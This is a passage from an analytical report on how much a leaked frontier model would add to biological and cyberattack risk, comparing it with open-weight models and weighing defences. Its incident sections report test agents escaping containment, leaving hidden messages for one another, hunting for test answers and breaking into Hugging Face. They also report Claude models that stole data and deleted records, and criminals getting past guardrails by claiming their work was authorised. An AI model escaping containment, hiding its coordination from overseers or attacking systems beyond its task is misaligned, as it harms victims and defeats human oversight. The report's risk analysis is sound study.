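A more serious form of the argument is that other models, rather than the internet, already provide the help a leaked model would. Someone who wants AI help with biology can use an open-weight model instead of stealing one. *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026) found that this open-weight model from Moonshot had dual-use abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and refused far fewer dangerous requests. The evaluators tested what the model could answer, not what a person could do with it, so their result indicates how much open-weight models have caught up but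 does not measure the danger itself. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that open models were generally four to eight months behind closed ones in late 2025, when the best models already outperformed experts with doctorates at writing protocols and troubleshooting.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a study of which dangerous questions models refuse, concludes that even the strongest safeguards offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are available. Protecting other models' weights from leaking also adds little in that case, even though an attacker might gain a great deal from having a model rather than none.

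What a leak adds therefore depends on the four- or eight-month difference between the stolen model and the best free one, and no laboratory trial has measured its effect. Hong and colleagues compared using models with using none. Their result provides some evidence about whether AI helps novices, but very little about what one more leak would add in 2026.

### Where the companies draw the line

AI companies have to judge the danger before such trials exist, and most of them set ability thresholds at which they add safeguards. Anthropic has two for biology. The lower one concerns help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and the higher one concerns new kinds. In September 2026, the company treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November, it judged that its stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz,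 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed with that judgement but doubted that the tests behind it would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

If Opus 5.5 has reached the lower threshold, a leaked copy without Anthropic's filters and monitoring could help some people with known weapons, though it is uncertain how many people it would help and how much.

The companies' evidence is indirect. Epoch AI examined the biology tests in their published reports on earlier models and found that automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models soon score close to the maximum on these, and it is uncertain what a high score means for real danger. Epoch AI nevertheless thought Anthropic was largely justified in adopting its stricter safeguards in 2025, because the tests could no longer rule the danger out. NTI (2026), an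 American non-profit that brings together evaluators from China, Europe and the United States, states that "None of these evaluations directly measure biological risk."

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2 December 2026) contains the most recent independent results. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, nearly three times the experts' 21.6% but only about three points above GPT-6 Astra. It did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on one other test and worse on two, so SecureBio found no sharp increase in biological ability. OpenAI also gave the testers a version without biological safeguards, which is closer to what a thief could end up with than the version customers use.

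SecureBio also found that, with the outer filters switched off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading checks on DNA orders, whereas previous models had refused all of them. Before the launch, OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused every request, but the correction would do little to stop someone who has the weights.

### New tools for an old model

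Even if a trial finds no uplift from one model, later models may provide it. Within about a year, models had improved on the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues identified, and top scores on the Virology Capabilities Test rose from 43.8% in April 2025 to about 61% in November 2026. Trials are also slow. The laboratory work in the novice trial ended in August 2025, and the results appeared six months later. If AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag is right, they had roughly caught up with the models in the trial by then.

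Even if a study finds no evidence that a model helps with a biological attack, a leaked copy of that model could still become more useful later. Without retraining it, the holder can connect it to new software and learn to ask better questions, and the developer cannot respond by restricting access.

Specialised biological AI tools, which predict the structure of proteins or design new ones, are the most obvious addition, but they are hard for non-specialists to use. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general models at choosing and operating such tools. The models could manage the first steps, which could lower the expertise a person needs. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) found that models had the knowledge to judge a protein's stability but often failed to operate the software. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2 frequently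 stopped too early, and many models sometimes invented a tool's output instead of running the tool. These failures are partly due to the software around the model, which anyone with a copy of the weights can improve.

To prevent misuse, some developers of biological tools publish only part of their methods. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. When SecureBio gave this test to the version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, the tools it rebuilt reached 78% to 107% of the originals' published performance. A tool that was unavailable when a model leaked may therefore become available later, and the leaked model may be able to use it.

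Weights can also hold knowledge that ordinary use does not bring out. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five leading models the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked them what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria, which were based on what the laboratories had decided. The models interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The test is small and comes from a company looking for partners in this work. But if a one-sentence hint can make that much difference, today's score is a poor upper limit on what people will get out of the same weights in two years.

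Automated laboratories could eventually reduce the need for people with laboratory skills as well. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI already tests for this with an exercise that measures how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can carry out alone.

All these additions also work with models that anyone can download. Two years after a leak, the stolen model may be more dangerous than on the day of the theft and still add nothing to what an attacker can do, because a newer free model does more with the same tools. The stolen model would remain a special danger only if open-weight models stopped improving in biology. Filtering their training data could stop that improvement, and free models would take much longer to match a leaked, unfiltered model.

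### The trial that would settle most

A trial to measure the uplift from a leak would need a different comparison from those made so far. One group would have the internet and the best open-weight model, and a second would have the internet and the best hosted model, with its safeguards removed as they would be after a theft. The difference between the two groups' results would be the uplift. A third group with no model would show whether AI helps at all. Participants would plan the work, choose materials and do the laboratory steps as one continuous project, using a harmless virus.

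The number of people needed depends on how often they succeed without help. Suppose the organisers want an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate at the usual 5% significance level. If they recruited novices, 6.6% of whom succeed without help, they would need about 320 in each group, or 960 in all, more than six times as many as Hong and colleagues had. If they recruited people with some biological training, and 20% of those succeeded without help, about 80 in each group would be enough. These people are also closer to the attackers Götting worries about most. If open-weight models are only months behind, a leak would probably improve success by less than a factor of two, and detecting that would take many more people in either case.

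Even the smaller version would be expensive. SecureBio estimates that an uplift study with enough participants would cost millions of dollars, compared with tens or hundreds of thousands to build a written test, and thinks researchers might manage one a year. Newer models would surpass the ones tested soon after the trial finished. Götting proposes recording in detail where the models helped or misled people, then finding written tests that predict those successes and failures. Researchers could run these tests on each new model within days and repeat the laboratory trial only when the scores changed enough to put the old result in doubt.

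## What a leaked model adds to an autonomous cyberattack

A model can carry out a whole cyberattack by itself, because all the work happens on computers. Testers can therefore put a model on a network alone and see how far it gets. A biological attack needs somebody in a laboratory, so researchers have to study how much a model helps a person.

In an autonomous attack, the model plans and carries out many steps of an intrusion without help, including finding a way in, responding to failures and deciding what to do next. A person still sets the purpose and usually the target, but UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes a 2026 campaign in which the AI agent picked a new target itself. The operator sent a single instruction over Telegram, and the agent made its choice after comparing software products by how severe their flaws were and how many people used them.

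### Computing power in place of skill

A criminal group that wants to attack twice as many companies normally needs additional skilled people. With a model that can work alone, it can rent more computers instead. AISI compared open-weight and hosted models on a simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. A full-length attempt by a model cost $85 or less.

A model that usually fails can still be useful to an attacker who can afford to run it many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model that succeeds one time in ten needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, while a model that succeeds seven times in ten needs two. AISI estimates that each attempt with the open-weight GLM-5.2 costs $46, so 22 attempts would cost about $1,000.

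However, attempts on a real network are not independent. A failed one can alert the defenders, and whatever stopped it may also stop the next twenty. An attacker would therefore pay much more for a reliable model than the cost of the extra attempts a less reliable one would need.

In tests that went wrong at Anthropic, single copies of Claude attacked real systems for roughly 10 to 34 hours. Renting enough H200 chips to run a model the size of Kimi K3 for 34 hours would cost about $2,500, and running several agents at once on the same chips would lower the cost of each attack. A ransomware gang could afford to rent these chips, but it could not match the computing power of a leading AI company.

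### The joint test of Kimi K3

In July 2026, the British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), updated in August, compares it with GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at hacking, and with the strongest American hosted models. The testers used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards taking control of the target through 41 known flaws in Chrome, and AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

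| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the network | Not reported | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best |

The hosted models' ExploitBench average comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks. The testers switched off the hosted models' outer safeguards, so the last column shows roughly what a thief would get, rather than a paying customer.

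UK AISI and CAISI concluded from the one complete attack that Kimi K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once somebody directs it to and gives it initial access. A well-run company would be harder to attack than the simulated one, which has no active defenders or defensive software, does not penalize the model for setting off alarms, and was designed to contain a route to the goal. The way Moonshot hosted the model meant the testers could run only some of their usual tests, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability depends on ExploitBench alone.

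If one of the strongest hosted models had leaked in July, attackers' success rate on the network would have risen from one in ten with Kimi K3 to six or seven in ten. On ExploitBench, they would have gone from no full takeovers to about 20 in 41. The second gain is larger because attackers can make up for an unreliable model by trying repeatedly, but not for one that never succeeds.

The difference has probably narrowed since then, because open-weight models trail hosted ones by only months, and GLM-5.3 scored well above Kimi K3 on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests. The difference also depends on which model leaks. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a review by a security tester, reports that Mythos Preview gained full control with 16 to 18 of the 41 flaws, while GPT-5.5 did so with one or two. The two models did about equally well on AISI's network. A thief who wanted to write exploits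 would therefore have gained far more from stealing Mythos Preview than GPT-5.5.

The Decoder suggests a possible reason why Kimi K3 is weaker at hacking than at other work. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training the model on Claude Fable's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain little of that skill. If this explanation is right, the filters on hosted models also slow the spread of hacking skill to open-weight models, and a leak would remove that obstacle. But Moonshot may just have put less effort into hacking.

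### Break-ins by models under test

The best evidence that models can carry out autonomous cyberattacks outside a simulation comes from accidents. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face while the company was testing their hacking ability. To measure the most they could do, OpenAI had weakened the models' refusals and left out the filters that customers face. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that a research model never meant for release carried out most of the attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

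OpenAI had tried to cut the agents off from the internet, but they got out through a previously unknown flaw. They left messages for one another in places OpenAI had not expected, shared what they found and looked for the answers to their test. They used exposed login details and more unknown flaws to get into Hugging Face's servers, and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend.

Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events in the attackers' log. It found that the agents had reached some internal datasets and credentials but had not tampered with the public models. It detected the intrusion itself and published an account on 16 July, without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day.

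Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They were stuck on a test of 898 problems, and 93% of the problems they discussed with one another were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. The agents made more progress attacking Hugging Face, a company with its own security team, than they did on those 198 problems, some of which may have no solution.

The break-in is strong evidence that high scores on simulated networks carry over to real ones, as OpenAI concluded. It is weaker evidence of what a thief could do with the same weights, because the agents had a very large amount of computing power and many of them pooled their discoveries for days. Some agents also declined to take part because they judged the attack unethical, though a thief could probably train that reluctance away. OpenAI has since encrypted the research model and removed its own researchers' access to it.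 The company expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. By September, Anthropic had found four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during hacking tests. In each case, Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

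| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, took user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database |
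| Unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it realised the company was real |

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which covers all but the Opus 4.6 case, the models used basic techniques against weak security and exploited no complex flaws. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations it had identified as victims, and neither had noticed anything. These cases are therefore good evidence that a model can attack a poorly protected organisation on its own. They are weaker evidence that stealing a top model would help an attacker, because a good open-weight model might have managed the same attacks. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three attacks, but a thief could run the model without them.

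Other incidents followed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a British government test in which Mythos 5, this time deliberately given internet access, took unauthorised actions on live systems. Kovacs's *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (2026) describes OpenAI models that broke into live systems and took private records after being asked only to look up public data.

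In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos takes a calmer view, arguing that the Hugging Face break-in was mainly a failure to contain a test and that long-established security basics still determine who gets hacked. That argument fits Anthropic's cases well but the Hugging Face case less well, because basic security could have protected the exposed login details but could not have fixed flaws that nobody knew about.

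### How criminals used models in 2026

All the models in those accidents were hosted or unreleased. Criminals use both hosted and open-weight models, and the open-weight ones have run attacks with little supervision. The campaign that began with one Telegram message used DeepSeek. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when the agent's first attempts failed, it searched for known critical flaws and moved on to more valuable ones.

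Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* reports that the campaign did not fully compromise any of its intended targets. The operator had also set up several other Chinese models and made limited use of Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools. Ampcus Cyber's *Chinese-Speaking Actor Uses DeepSeek and Hermes Agent for Autonomous Cyberattacks* adds that security settings stopped the fully automated attacks, but that the operator had more success by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on eleven more.

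Less skilled attackers have done better. NDTV's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Guardrails To Boost Cyberattacks, Says CrowdStrike* describes four hacking groups that used both Claude and DeepSeek between May and August. Two of them had limited technical expertise but still broke into several targets. The groups exploited common, fixable weaknesses quickly and at large scale, using no new techniques or unknown flaws. They often got past the models' safeguards by claiming the work was authorised. They almost always chose older models, partly to save money, so the lack of a better model was probably not what held them back.

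SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) describes the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to write an exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's maker. They planned to use it on many victims at once, but their own mistakes probably interfered, and the maker has since fixed the flaw. Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026) reports that Google did not identify the model but doubts it was Google's own Gemini.

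Some attackers now do more with the same number of people. Acronis' *BOSSAI* reports that one operator used 12 AI agents against organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. The Taiwanese company TeamT5 found that Chinese state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine work to AI, according to OODA Loop's *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*. TeamT5 could not always tell which model the groups used, but it found that DeepSeek was popular. The groups may also have had other reasons to attack more often.

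Criminals can also use the best hosted models without stealing any weights. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) describes a hacking tool that runs on stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google access keys, so the keys' owners pay for the attacks. The seller's claim of 1,072 findings on 199 machines is unverified. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over models other people have left exposed and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

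Providers can cancel stolen keys, which may be one reason interest in open-weight models is growing. Help Net Security reports that the security company Bitsight followed 16 criminal forums from February to August and found that mentions of models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply. One reseller offered GLM for about a twentieth of the official price. SentinelOne's *LLMs & Ransomware* predicts that the more capable ransomware gangs will eventually run their own models by default.

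Much of this market is weaker than advertised. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* describes the leaked source code of a "hacker AI" service, which was an ordinary open-weight Mistral model that summarised public articles. About 200 of its 4,000 registered users had paid for it. The same Russian study collected 55 documented cases of AI in cyberattacks. Only five involved autonomous or nearly autonomous models, and those five included lawful research and laboratory accidents. In June, a security researcher told Axios that many of the AI-written exploits and malware seen so far were not very good, because most users lacked the skill to get better results from the models.

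### The case that a leak adds little

One argument that another leak would make little difference to hacking is that attackers already have tools and skills. For 25 years, anyone has been able to download programs such as Metasploit and nmap, which help find and exploit weaknesses. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), the security researcher Niels Provos writes that each of these tools set off the same debate as AI, and that the answer was always to give them to defenders. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, points out that low-skilled criminals could already buy ready-made phishing kits and ransomware services. At the other extreme, a state able to steal weights from a leading AI company already employs very good hackers.

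Open-weight models further weaken the case for worrying about leaks. Lawfare describes a non-expert attacker who relied on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 for much of the planning and technical work. It argues that the same person could now get as much automation from Qwen 3.6, which runs on the attacker's own machine, and that ordinary hacking no longer needs the best models.

Autonomous models are only partly comparable to older tools such as Metasploit. A Metasploit user has to know what to do with it, whereas an autonomous model makes those choices itself, which is why two groups with little expertise could break into several targets. The models they used were old and cheap, and one was open-weight. These cases support the claims that AI has made unskilled attackers more dangerous and that a leak would add little for them.

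The argument is harder to settle for finding new flaws, the ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, who founded a company called AISLE that sells AI for finding and repairing flaws, tested whether cheap models could find two of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. He isolated the faulty code and gave it to eight models, most of them open-weight. All eight, including a version of gpt-oss that uses only 3.6 billion of its weights at a time, found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Only the larger gpt-oss fully worked out a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

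Semgrep, which sells a competing kind of code scanner, objected that Fort had done the hardest part for his models by giving them the right few lines and some hints, whereas Mythos Preview had to search a whole program. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave three leading hosted models and two that the company classed as open-source eight attempts each at the same flaws. None found either flaw reliably when given the whole file. When given only the faulty function, all three hosted models found the FreeBSD flaw, as did one of the others in most attempts, but no model could reliably explain the whole OpenBSD flaw. Because the hosted models were also unreliable with the whole file, the test is stronger evidence of a gap between Mythos Preview and all the other models than of one between hosted and open-weight models.

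A second replication, sometimes cited alongside Fort's, used no open-weight models. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that the company Vidoc combined GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with an open coding agent. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, and GPT-5.4 missed it every time. In Semgrep's earlier tests, Opus 4.6 missed the same flaw in all eight runs when it searched the whole file. The instructions and software around a model can therefore matter as much as the model, which is Fort's main claim.

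Provos provides better evidence that open-weight models can make real discoveries. His free software divides a search among several agents, records what they have tried and makes them test each suspicion by running code. Using GLM 5.1, it found a flaw that had been in a widely used library for 18 years. He estimates that a search costs roughly $30 to $150 at official prices, depending on the model. However, a smaller model could not run the process at all, and Provos used the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 to work out how seriously an attacker could exploit the flaw.

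False alarms are the main weakness of the cheap models. After a reader's challenge, Fort gave six of them the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. Only the larger gpt-oss correctly called the code safe every time, while three models reported in every run a flaw that no longer existed. If a model finds all ten faulty functions in a program of 10,000 but also raises a false alarm on 10% of the others, it will report 1,009 flaws, of which about one in a hundred is real.

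A model that can write working exploits can sort through such a list itself by attacking each suspected flaw. Epoch AI thinks earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's practical advantage is more that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. The evidence from its use is mixed. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, and Fort says AISLE's system found six more afterwards. But according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Mythos found 271 of the 423 security flaws that Firefox fixed in April 2026.

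The argument for a small marginal risk is therefore strong for ordinary crime, in which attackers exploit known weaknesses that their victims haven't fixed. It is weaker for attacks that require finding a new flaw and using it to take full control of a well-protected system, because Kimi K3 scored zero at this while the best hosted models did well. A thief would also have to build or download the surrounding software, but Provos's is free.

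### A faster attacker or a new kind of attacker

A model could help attackers carry out familiar attacks faster, more cheaply and more often, or it could let people carry out attacks they could never have managed before, however long they tried. Nearly all the criminal cases of 2026 fit the first description. The Hugging Face break-in comes closest to the second, but the agents had access to a leading AI company's computing power.

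A controlled trial could help show whether a leak would mainly make existing attackers faster or create a new kind of attacker. Like the trial suggested for biology, it would compare the best open-weight model with a leading hosted model without its safeguards, but it would include both novices and experienced hackers. Everyone would have the same computing budget and several weeks to attack a simulated network with active defenders. The results would suggest faster attackers if the hosted model only helped experienced hackers finish sooner, and a new kind of attacker if novices used it to break into networks that the other novices never entered.

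Testers could also measure how success changes with spending on computing power. If GLM-5.2 still stalled around step 11 on AISI's network with ten times as much computing power, an attacker would need a better model or a skilled person to get further. If it kept advancing, a rich but unskilled group could use money in place of skill and would become much more dangerous.

Investigators of real attacks rarely get the chance to record whether the flaw was already known, how skilled the operator was, how much the operator did by hand, and which model was involved. Unit 42 and CrowdStrike learned as much as they did only because the attackers had left their own servers open to anyone. Cases found this way over-represent careless attackers. Hosted models are probably over-represented too, because their providers can see and report misuse. This may partly explain RUSI's finding that most documented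 criminal use involves hosted models. A skilled group running a stolen model on its own machines might never appear in the record.

A leak that only makes attackers faster could still do great harm. In a hypothetical example, a country's security teams can handle 50 serious break-ins a week. Criminals using an open-weight model attempt 400 a week and succeed in one out of ten, so the teams can handle all 40. If the criminals switch to a stolen model that costs the same to run but succeeds seven times in ten, there are 280 break-ins a week, and 230 of the victims get no help.

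## Whether defences can cancel a leaked capability

The 280 break-ins a week in that example would continue only while the victims' networks stayed as weak as they were on the day of the theft. A stolen model gets no new training unless its holders pay for it, while the people it threatens can repair their software and run their networks differently. If they do enough of this, the danger fades even though every copy survives, so it is not irreversible in the strongest sense. Biological defences can improve too, but more slowly.

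### The Shadow Brokers leak

In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, an American intelligence agency. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. The NSA had known about the flaw for more than five years and told Microsoft only after learning of the theft.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft publishes a repair for the versions of Windows it still supports. |
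| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue. |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry, a program that locks files and demands a ransom, uses it to spread around the world. |
| 13 May 2017 | Microsoft publishes an emergency repair for older versions such as Windows XP. |
| 27 June 2017 | A second attack, NotPetya, uses the same flaw. |

Microsoft had fixed the flaw in March, 59 days before WannaCry struck. According to the British National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), the attack still hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and other trusts in England's health service, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Most of the infected health service computers ran Windows 7, so their owners could have installed the fix. The service's technology body had sent alerts in March and April. It had also inspected 88 trusts,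 none of which passed, but it could not force them to act.

A security researcher activated a kill switch in WannaCry on the first evening of the attack, which stopped the program from locking more machines.

Two years later, up to 1.7 million machines connected directly to the internet were still vulnerable, according to figures relayed in *Two years after WannaCry, a million computers remain at risk* (Dissent, 2019). That count left out machines inside private networks. Dark Reading's *EternalBlue Longevity Underscores Patching Problem* gives a lower figure, under a million servers, but reports that the security company McAfee still detected attacks on this flaw more often than any other network threat. Some owners could not practically install the patch. A researcher quoted by Healthcare Dive said that many medical devices ran outdated versions of Windows and could not be updated without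 being completely remodelled.

The danger from EternalBlue did fade, but only as fast as people installed the repair, and the worst attacks came after the repair existed.

A single patch closed the flaw that EternalBlue used, but a leaked model can search for new flaws. However, the model's developer still has the original and can run it on the same software with more computing power than most thieves have. If the developer and the thief find the same flaws, the software's makers can patch them before the thief attacks.

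There is some evidence of such overlap. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained in May 2026 that duplicate reports were swamping the project's private security mailing list because people using the same AI tools kept finding the same flaws.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic began this kind of search in April 2026, before any known theft, through Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for other companies, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems and classed 400 of them as serious.

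Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain many of these projects. The May figures below for reports and repairs come from Openwall (2026), a security mailing list that quoted Anthropic's public count. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
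| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws repaired | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws repaired doubled, but the backlog still tripled. Maintainers repaired 532 flaws in just over five months, and at that rate they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. Part of the backlog may not need repair, because Anthropic sent maintainers 3,225 reports that outside security firms had not checked. The firms confirmed 94% of the flaws they did check.

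VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, is much more critical in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counts only 217 repairs in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 of them since September. Anthropic's figure of 629 covers every repair Anthropic knows of, and the ledger appears to lag behind. The maintainers of curl rejected 19 of 34 published reports and rated six others as minor.

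VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it could credit to Anthropic. This is some evidence that the flaws are less useful to attackers than Anthropic's announcements implied. But it is weak evidence about a leak, because someone with a stolen copy of the model could find the thousands of flaws Anthropic has not yet made public.

Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average. That average can only include flaws already repaired, so it leaves out the slowest cases. Some maintainers had asked the company to send its reports more slowly. Infosecurity Magazine adds that the team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, went from about nine security messages a month to roughly 70.

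Companies can repair their own code faster because they don't have to persuade a volunteer to read a report first. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic product used Claude Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws.

### Trusted Access and the cost of repair

OpenAI also gives defenders early access. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the company was extending its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, starting with a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that another OpenAI product, Codex Security, had by then helped fix more than 3,000 serious flaws.

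In November 2026, OpenAI gave a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 new high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed repairs, which saves them some work. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a figure of $1.2 million for the cost of the Linux search, or about $1,270 a flaw, and a claim that the owners had repaired every flaw. International Business Times does not confirm that claim.

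The Firefox result shows the limits of fixing only the flaws that one model can find. Mozilla, which makes the browser, had already fixed 271 flaws it found with Mythos Preview in the spring. Some of the 81 that turned up later may be in new code, and others may have been too hard for the earlier model to find. Defenders who fix every flaw one leaked model can find are protected from that model for a while, but they have to start again whenever the software changes or a better model leaks.

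Finding software flaws now takes fewer resources than fixing them. Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, describes a hobbyist who used GPT-5.6 Sol to check code he had examined years before and found a severe flaw in Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, within two hours. He reported it, and the maintainers issued a repair. By contrast, IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat have committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to a single repair programme. Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* reports that the programme has fixed just over 400 new flaws in Java libraries since June.

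After maintainers publish a repair, users still have to install it. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) describes data from 13,000 organisations on flaws that attackers were already known to exploit. The organisations had fully repaired only 26% of these flaws, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time for a full repair had risen from 32 days to 43. The data predate the surge in AI bug-finding, so security teams probably have more repairs to install now.

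Publishing a patch can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such public clues into working exploits, leaving less time to install the patch. If he is right, even a leaked model too weak to find new flaws is dangerous, because attackers can use it to study each new patch and attack machines that don't have it yet.

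### Open weights in defenders' hands

Some people expect the spread of capable models to help defenders more than attackers. In the industry letter of July 2026, Microsoft and the other signatories argued that open weights let many teams find and repair flaws, as open-source software did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that OpenAI also thinks wider access could make security economics more favourable to defenders by making flaws quicker and easier to find and fix.

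The best example is Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after safeguards on hosted models blocked the work. Agents running on the open-weight model reconstructed the attack in hours, a job that usually takes people days. Hugging Face now advises other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It also wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

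Developers of hosted models could solve much of this problem by checking who defenders are in advance and lifting the safeguards for them, as OpenAI and Anthropic have started to do. But the checks can be easy to pass, and people who pass them can still face limits. The hobbyist told Fernholz that he joined OpenAI's programme by uploading a photograph of his driving licence, but that the company seemed to have made the model less useful for finding flaws. Other security workers complained that such limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the refusals removed.

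Amodei does not accept that broad access must favour defenders, and thinks it at least as likely to favour attackers. In cybersecurity, the evidence from 2026 supports part of each view. Defenders have the advantage of being able to search their own code first and see how it works, but an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. Models have made it much faster to find flaws and somewhat faster to write repairs, but they have not yet helped hospitals install those repairs faster.

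A leak helps defenders less than a release does, because most banks and hospitals will not use stolen weights, and they could already use the developer's hosted version. Hugging Face's investigation is therefore a good argument for publishing some capable models, but it provides little support for a leak.

### Biological defences

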